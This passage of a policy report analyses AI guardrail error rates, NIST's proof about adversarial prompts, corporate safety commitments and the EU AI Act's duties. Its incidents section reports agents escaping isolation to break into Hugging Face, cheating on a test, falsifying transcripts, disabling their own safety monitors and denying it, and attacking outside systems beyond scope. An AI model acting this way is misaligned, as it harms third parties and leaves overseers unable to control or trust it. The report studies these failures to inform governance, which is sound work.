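| Allowed | 0.5 | about 98,990 |

The guardrail blocks about 1,000 harmless actions a day, and fewer than 1% of its alarms (9.5 out of roughly 1,009) are real. At two minutes per alarm, human review would take about 34 hours of work a day. Consent fatigue is likely at that volume.

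The guardrail also misses harmful actions fairly often. With 95% recall and ten harmful actions a day, at least one would get through on about 40% of days (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if the misses are independent. With the 76% recall of the trained WebGuard model, at least one would get through on 94% of days. Independence is a strong assumption, because if one attacker sends the same email ten times, the guardrail may catch every copy or none. The chance of any miss would then be only 5%, but a miss would let through all ten.

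TS-Guard's test result can be misleading unless it is adjusted for how often harmful actions occur in use. About 83% of its alarms were correct on Mou and colleagues' 1,220 steps, 29% of which were unsafe. If ten in 100,000 actions were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about 0.1% of its alarms would be correct.

A company can reduce false alarms by checking fewer actions. Suppose only 2,000 of the 100,000 actions could move money or send data outside the company, and all ten harmful actions are among them. A guardrail applied only to those 2,000 would raise about 20 false alarms a day, and nearly a third of its alarms would be real. This works only if the company knows which actions can do harm and the agent has no access to tools that would let it do harm in other ways.

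### What NIST's proof shows

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make an AI system break its rules. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, based the proof on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 finding that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unprovable.

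Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, represents a guardrail as a checker, C(T, p). It returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. Vassilev first considers an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy for this system forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer one that is also forbidden. The main theorem is that every checker has a blind spot, a true statement T for which

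C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a large number n. For a forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, T must be true for some of them.
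3. Suppose the checker could verify T for one of these prompts. A simple program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
4. That program needs only about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed amount for its instructions. For a large enough n, it is shorter than n bits. But it outputs a prompt that, according to T, no program this short can output, which is a contradiction.

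The statement that the checker cannot verify is therefore about the length of the programs that could produce a prompt, while a guardrail needs to determine whether the prompt is forbidden. The search in step 3 even requires a way to list the forbidden prompts. The theorem alone does not establish NIST's broader conclusion that some prompt will always get past the guardrails.

That conclusion also depends on the claim that human language gives attackers endless ways to disguise what they want. The claim is plausible, and Vassilev cites experiments in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. But it is an empirical claim about guardrails that interpret language. Rewording a prompt can't get it past a guardrail that rejects every prompt, though such a guardrail is useless. The wording of a customer's email also can't change a €200 limit in the payment system, although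 it might persuade a supervisor to approve an exception.

Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, but Vassilev argues that the list is far too long for anyone to test.

Based on this result, NIST recommends that organisations use "red teams" to look for new adversarial prompts before attackers find them, keep updating their guardrails against the prompts they discover, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding a successful prompt, so defenders can still make the search harder. Vassilev says the goal is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

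This advice is sound even if the proof establishes less than NIST claims. Guardrails that interpret language make errors in every test described above, and new attacks appear after a test ends. If a company tests its guardrail only once, before launch, its records show only how the guardrail performed against attacks known at the time.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened while AI developers were testing or using their own agents, often with some controls deliberately switched off. These incidents are better evidence about how organisations set up and maintain controls than about how well a complete set would work.

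In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California has sued OpenAI over it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects to cheat on the test. About 700 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete.

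The agents were not fully isolated from one another, and METR found that some recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. Agents also falsified small passages in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Logs that an agent can alter are poor evidence for both auditors and the developer.

The agents' message board operated for several days. Activity fell after many runs ended on 12 July, but METR does not know why so many ended at once, so the drop is not good evidence that a shutdown mechanism worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and, because of the volume of data, relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that every redaction important to the conclusions is noted in the report.

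The four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and they had a simpler cause. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard for this kind of test. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

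Anthropic writes in its September 2026 assessment that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It had earlier explained that the models simply believed they were in a simulation, but it now thinks they disregarded evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. A separate incident involving Mythos 5 occurred during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model again ran without its cybersecurity safeguards, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

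The third case involved routine work. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring during tasks and that one then denied it. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that two agents were involved. The tasks were internal coding work, and OpenAI did not count the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The cause is still unknown. The monitoring failed Anderson's requirement that a control be tamper-proof.

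| Incident | Control | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Isolation between agents | Incomplete |
| | Limits of the assigned task | Ignored by agents |
| Four incidents in Anthropic's tests | Isolation from the internet | Misconfigured |
| | Cybersecurity safeguards | Switched off for the tests |
| | Instructions on permitted targets | Absent |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Isolation from the internet | Absent by design |
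| | Cybersecurity safeguards | Switched off for the test |
| OpenAI's coding agents | Safety monitoring | Present, but agents could weaken it |

Several of these failures were ordinary setup mistakes, which a more accurate guardrail model would not have prevented. A document could have recorded each control as in place, and Anthropic did this in its prompts when it told the model that it had no internet access.

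Detection was also slow. The Next Web observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had learned of their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August. The public record may understate how well automated controls work, because companies have less reason to publicise attempts that their software stopped.

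### Layers, and controls that worked

The usual reply to these failures is that no single control should have to stop everything. Anthropic describes secure infrastructure as one of several necessary layers, and argues that its models should behave well when other layers fail. If the two guardrails' errors were independent, adding a second guardrail with the same error rates to the illustration above would reduce the chance of missing at least one of the ten harmful actions from 40% to about 2.5%. It would also nearly double the number of false alarms.

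If both guardrails make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. A guardrail that relies on the agent's account of events can fail together with the agent, as Anthropic found when it tested its monitors against its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents. The cybersecurity classifiers it uses for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. But another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three, because it accepted the model's own statements that the environment was simulated.

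Layers therefore help most when they depend on different information, as a network block and a monitor of the model's reasoning do. Anthropic's tests were also retrospective, so the company already knew what the incidents looked like, and some of the monitors were new.

There is some public evidence of controls stopping harm in real use, though less than there is from tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted attempts to use Claude for malicious purposes, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance, between December 2025 and August 2026. The wrongdoers were human, and Anthropic relied on a team of investigators as well as software. These cases show that monitoring can lead to intervention, but not what share of misuse it catches.

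In a closer example, an OpenAI model deliberately bypassed a security scanner during a long task, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI restricted access to the model and built a new monitor, which OpenAI says reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session, and could in principle catch a split purchase. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that OpenAI had seen no major safeguard failures in the several weeks since it restored limited access. That is a short period, and OpenAI can count only the failures it noticed.

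## Do organisations keep voluntary commitments?

AI companies made their first major promises to a government in 2023, and most of the evidence on whether they kept them comes from the companies. Older industries offer better evidence. US manufacturing plants have reported their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987, so researchers can compare plants that joined a voluntary programme with plants that stayed out.

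### An industry code without penalties

Public trust in the US chemical industry fell steeply in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution prevention, worker safety and emergency planning.

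Like most AI frameworks, Responsible Care covered how a firm managed itself but did not specify the results it had to achieve. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but they set their own targets, and a firm could comply by using less office paper. Companies also assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

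King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and these owned about a third of the plants. Raw emissions would have made a poor comparison, because large plants emit more than small ones and some chemicals are far more toxic than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted each plant's releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol:

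E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₄₆e₂₄₆

They then calculated each plant's relative emissions, R = E − E\*, where E\* is the amount expected from a plant of the same size, industry branch and year. A positive R means a plant is dirtier than its peers. They averaged R across each firm's plants and measured how that average changed from year to year.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began. When King and Lenox used a stricter model that compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They are therefore more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

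A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a larger adverse effect. It used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and adjusted for the fact that firms chose whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent non-member plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

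King and Lenox suggest a reason why membership might make firms worse. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Membership gave them evidence of good intentions to show a court or a journalist after an accident, and made them harder to distinguish from cleaner firms. This eased the pressure on them, so they had less reason to spend money on improvements.

### A standard with outside auditors

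ISO 14001 is ISO's environmental management-system standard, so it is closely related to ISO/IEC 42001. A facility reviews its environmental practices, sets its own goals, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems. An outside auditor can certify the result and must then recertify it every year. In the early 2000s, initial certification cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

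Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US facilities, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in violation of air-pollution law. Because certified facilities might differ from the others in ways that also affect compliance, they first estimated how likely each facility was to seek certification, given its size, past violations, inspections and other characteristics. They then estimated the effect of certification after adjusting for that likelihood.

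According to the model, certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation by about seven percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year. On simple averages, certified facilities were in violation 11.4% of the time and the rest 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on whether the model adjusted correctly for which facilities joined. The finding held in several other versions of the model, but Potoski and Prakash had no data on other voluntary programmes that might explain part of the reduction.

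This is the most encouraging result for ISO/IEC 42001, but the outcome that improved was compliance with a law that inspectors already enforced. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if mandatory rules were weaker, and in many countries a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 is subject to few binding AI rules.

### When the law requires a plan

In the 1990s, fourteen US states required plants that used toxic chemicals to plan how they would prevent pollution. The laws let each plant choose its own goals and methods. In this report's terms, the duty was mandatory but covered only documentation.

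Management-based regulation still changed what the plants did. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that those in the fourteen states with such regulations had larger falls in toxic releases and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, summarise a Harvard conference at which Bennear put the difference from comparable facilities at nearly 60,000 pounds of toxic chemicals.

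Their explanation is that looking for improvements takes time, so managers may never discover changes that would save money as well as reduce pollution. A legal duty to plan makes them look, and they tend to adopt the profitable options they find. The same mechanism could work for AI. A company that has to list everything its procurement agent can access may notice that the agent has a payroll password it never uses, and removing it costs almost nothing. Many of the conference's participants doubted that planning alone would produce changes that need heavy investment or a different business strategy. For an AI developer, such changes might include holding back a profitable model.

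### What separates the programmes that worked

The managers and regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed repeatedly mentioned outside audit, which seems to be the clearest difference between ISO 14001 and early Responsible Care, as a safeguard against shirking. Responsible Care later allowed a more direct test of this safeguard by making outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* also reports no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 chemical facilities.

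A likely reason is that an auditor can only check what a programme requires. If the code lets each firm choose its own targets, a firm with modest targets can pass every audit without polluting less. The facilities with ISO 14001 also chose their own goals, but air-pollution law set a minimum they did not control.

| Programme | What stood behind it | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Pressure from other members | Members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly |
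| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Compulsory outside certification | No discernible effect of certification on emissions or accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Yearly outside audits, alongside enforced air-pollution law | About 25 fewer days a year in violation, according to the model |
| Pollution-prevention planning | Law in fourteen states | Larger falls in toxic releases |

Penalties seem to matter more than audits alone. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators police one another's safety. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It is backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its own assessment to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies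 and less competition, so penalties may not explain all of the difference. King's later article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says effective programmes have both outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and impartial evaluation of whether members comply.

Who joins a voluntary scheme can make it look better or worse than it is. Coglianese and Nash describe an EPA scheme for metal finishers, launched in 1998, whose roughly 300 members could show large improvements since 1992, though many of these came before the scheme existed. In another EPA scheme, 33/50, companies pledged to cut their releases of selected chemicals, and releases did fall. An early evaluation credited the scheme, but Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that joining it was not associated with the decline. An AI company can likewise promise to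 do what it already does, so an outsider would need to know its earlier practices before giving it credit for keeping the promise.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, help people identify AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and use AI to address major social problems.

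The scope of the commitments was less clear than it appears from the list. For the first signatories, they covered only models more powerful than any available at the time. For the second group, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best model, so a company that never built a more powerful one had no commitments to keep.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into three: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. They looked for evidence in what each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and did not use leaks, journalism or outside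 analysis.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13% (four indicators). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Apple. The commitment was a poor fit for a few signatories because they largely did not develop models.

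A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company has a good security reason not to describe how it guards its most valuable files. Some of the eleven may have had excellent protection. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that companies could usually disclose more without weakening their security. They treat the missing evidence as a flaw in the commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

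A positive score shows only that a company published a document describing a practice. Nobody outside the company tested whether the practice worked. The study also has no measurement from before the commitments, so it cannot show whether the White House changed what any company did. It is best read as a measure of how much signatories documented in public, and even by that undemanding standard they fell short on almost half of the indicators.

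Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what counts as evidence of completion, fit each company's role in the supply chain, and allow public verification, for instance through a report six months after signing. The White House accord of September 2026 partly meets these recommendations by requiring an outside auditor or evaluator.

### The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

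Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

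These company safety frameworks differ in detail but usually have three parts. The first is a set of capability thresholds, such as the "high" and "critical" levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model reaches the critical level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The second part lists the safeguards that each threshold triggers, such as stronger protection of the model's weights or filters against misuse. The third sets out who makes the decision. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

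Everyone in that chain works for the company or sits on its board. The framework can therefore set strict requirements for models that cross a threshold, while the company controls the tests that determine whether a model has crossed it.

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate. Almost none had specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, the subject of the central promise made in Seoul. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall was in things that at least one competitor already did.

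The criteria are demanding. A low score means that an outsider could not use the framework to predict when the company would stop, not that the company's models are dangerous.

### Rewriting a promise

Companies can also change these documents whenever they like. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and added a clause allowing it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the competitor. The revision also removed persuasion from the capabilities that the framework tracks and left it to other company policies.

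Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026. It removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the unilateral commitment, made in 2023, to hold back models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping model training while its competitors continued. The company also added some promises, including regular public reports on the risks of its models. METR has since reviewed one of these reports.

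Both companies similarly cited competition as their reason. The argument has some force, because the world may be no safer if one careful developer stops and three careless ones continue. But it applies to any costly promise in a competitive industry, so outsiders should expect companies to weaken such promises when keeping them becomes expensive. The nuclear operators Rees studied faced less of this problem because government regulation limited competition between them.

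Publishing a revision at least allows people to object to it, unlike a quiet change to a limit in a company's own software.

### Gates that held and gates that did not

OpenAI has slowed or stopped work on its models several times since July 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused some of its most advanced training, including part of GPT-6 Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It then delayed Astra's release for further safety tests after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach the critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

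OpenAI went ahead with the release in September with the critical rating, the first it had given any model for cybersecurity. The threshold led OpenAI to do more testing, limit the most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, and delay the public release of the rest of the model by a few weeks. This is roughly how such a framework is meant to work, though OpenAI chose the tests and judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

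A clearer example followed within weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. No law forced OpenAI to withhold it, and doing so left the company without a new product in a fast-moving market. The commercial disadvantage was limited, however, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

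Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to hold back unilaterally, so a company may pause even when its policy no longer requires it to. The delay may have little practical effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because smaller-scale research would continue during the delay.

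Companies have also failed to keep much easier commitments, which required them only to publish a document on time, not to withhold a product. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the standard summary of a model's tests and limitations, until about three weeks later. Google had told TechCrunch that the card would come later because the release was experimental, but people were already using the model. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, published only a draft framework by the February 2025 deadline. It then missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

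The most damaging failures happened at stages where there was no check. A check before public release does not cover a model that developers are still training or testing, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened. OpenAI now describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. This earlier check is more useful, although a model can still cause trouble during the evaluation itself.

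The cases where a gate held are evidence that voluntary commitments can restrain a company, and GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of them. But they are a biased sample, because a company has good reason to announce that it withheld a model and little reason to announce that it released one despite poor test results. All of these pauses also came after the July break-in, when politicians and the press were watching AI developers closely. The older studies suggest that companies are most likely to keep their word under such scrutiny, which tends to fade.

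### The case for voluntary measures

Supporters of voluntary measures argue first that they can be adopted quickly. The 2023 White House statement described commitments that the companies had chosen "to undertake immediately", which were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices for highly capable agents within months of the incidents that prompted them. Few legislatures or standards bodies could have acted as quickly.

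The second argument for voluntary commitments is flexibility. Wang and colleagues criticise how the White House commitments worked, but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk, and follow one set of practices across countries with different laws. Coglianese and Nash add that managers know more than regulators about their own operations, so they are often better placed to find the risks. Regulators may also lack the staff to look for them. Potoski and Prakash note that between 1996 and 1998 US authorities inspected fewer than 1% of 122,226 large regulated facilities for all three of air, water and land pollution.

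The third argument is that lawmakers can learn from voluntary practice what to require. Nobody knew in 2023 which capability thresholds made sense, and a legislature that set them then would probably have chosen badly. Developers wrote and revised their own thresholds, so legislators had examples to work from when they began passing laws that hold developers to their published frameworks.

The first two arguments are sound reasons why voluntary measures are convenient, but they are not evidence that companies carry them out. Coglianese and Nash, who are broadly sympathetic, conclude that programmes aimed at management practices can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main protection. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company appear to have acted when it has changed nothing, which might lead a government to delay a law it needs.

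Learning from voluntary practice also requires measuring the results. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because a law required chemical plants, members and non-members alike, to report their emissions. They found that the programme was not working, and observed that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent reports. Researchers can count the developers that have published a framework, but they have no common record of incidents, near-misses and blocked actions for comparing developers that signed a commitment with those that did not.

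## What does mandatory regulation require that voluntary frameworks do not?

Much of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires what the voluntary frameworks recommend: risk assessments, written procedures and records. The main difference is that companies can't leave parts out. An organisation that follows NIST's framework may skip the subcategory on deactivating a system, but a company that sells a high-risk system in the EU will have to provide a means of stopping it. Authorities will be able to demand evidence, order the product off the market and impose fines.

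Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months.

### Which systems the duties cover

The EU AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

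The procurement agent that buys laptops and the shop's refund agent would probably fall outside both groups. Either could lose a lot of money without being high-risk under the Act, because the high-risk rules are about health, safety and fundamental rights. Voluntary frameworks will therefore remain the main source of guidance for many business agents even after the postponed rules apply.

A program that ranks job applicants' CVs is an example of a high-risk system. The company that develops it and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The provider has most of the duties.

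A provider can also conclude that a system in one of the eight areas poses no significant risk. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

### Seven duties, sorted by kind

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended duties in full. The table sorts seven of the main duties by what they mostly require.

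| Article | What the provider must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test it before sale | Process, with records |
| 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | Write a file that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date | Documentation |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic event logs | Technical capability |
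| 14, human oversight | Enable people to monitor, override and stop the system | Technical capability, with processes for the deployer |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each | Technical capability |
| 17, quality management | Run a quality management system based on written policies and procedures | Process and documentation |
| 72, monitoring after release | Collect and review experience from use, following a written plan | Process and documentation |

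Four of the EU AI Act's seven requirements for high-risk systems mainly concern process or documentation. The clearest example is Article 11, which requires a technical file. Under Annex IV, the file must include a description of the system and how the provider developed it, the arrangements for human oversight, test results, the risk management system and the standards the provider applied. The provider must keep the file available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

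Article 17 lists 13 things that a quality management system must include, such as a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for testing and for reporting serious incidents, and a statement of who is responsible for what. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 would recognise most of them.

Article 72 requires monitoring, but not necessarily a runtime control. The Act defines this monitoring as activities to "collect and review experience gained from the use" of systems on the market, as quoted in the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. The CV-ranking company could do part of this by asking employers for complaints every few months. The original Act required the European Commission to impose a common template for the monitoring plan. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027.

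The same pattern appears in Article 16, which lists 12 duties of providers. Nine concern procedures, records, labels, assessments or registration, such as keeping documents and attaching the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules). The other three are to meet the technical requirements, to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and to make the system accessible to people with disabilities. The duty to meet the technical requirements is more important than this count suggests, because it includes everything in Articles 9 to 15.

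Article 9 of the EU AI Act regulates the provider's risk management process, but it can force a change in the product. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. NIST's framework has no equivalent binding order, so an adopter could respond to a serious design flaw with only a warning in the manual.

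Even so, Article 9 leaves much to the provider's judgement. The provider chooses the test metrics and thresholds, but must set them in advance and make them suit the system's purpose. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the article gives no numerical limit. The duty also starts from known or reasonably foreseeable risks. Paul and Nandy point out that large models can acquire abilities that nobody could predict from smaller ones, so some risks may become identifiable only after release.

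Mavračić describes the Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as all "primarily textual or process-oriented", because they define what information must exist. The description fits Annex IV and Article 72, the two parts of the Act that Mavračić discusses, but not Articles 12, 14 and 15, which a provider cannot satisfy by writing a document.

### What has to exist in the running system

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations, monitor the system after release and supervise its operation. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases, and an authority with good reason can ask a provider for access to the logs that provider controls.

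The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the provision, shows that the law sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public square. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of the CV-ranking program has to decide for itself which events matter.

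*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible, or from oversight that existed only in name. For example, a log might show that a recruiter confirmed 200 rejections in ten minutes, but not what the recruiter looked at before confirming them.

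The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the Act's clearest requirement for a way to intervene. The people who oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement addresses the problem of the trading agent that stops halfway through a set of trades. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

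A stop button is a weaker control than an enforcement point because a person has to notice the problem and press the button, and the Act sets no maximum time for the system to halt. Paul and Nandy give the example of an advisory agent that retrieves information, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds, which is too fast for a reviewer to intervene. In such a case, the button probably can't prevent the first bad decision, though it can prevent the second. Article 14 also requires oversight abilities, such as stopping the system, only "as appropriate and proportionate", and lets the provider leave some oversight measures for the deployer to carry out.

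The Act comes closest to an approval gate in its rule for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the log must name them. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, and these authorities are among the most likely users of the technology.

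Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist errors, faults and attempts by outsiders to manipulate them. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. This requires engineering, but the Act sets no pass mark, so Paul and Nandy had to construct one. Backup and fail-safe plans are optional.

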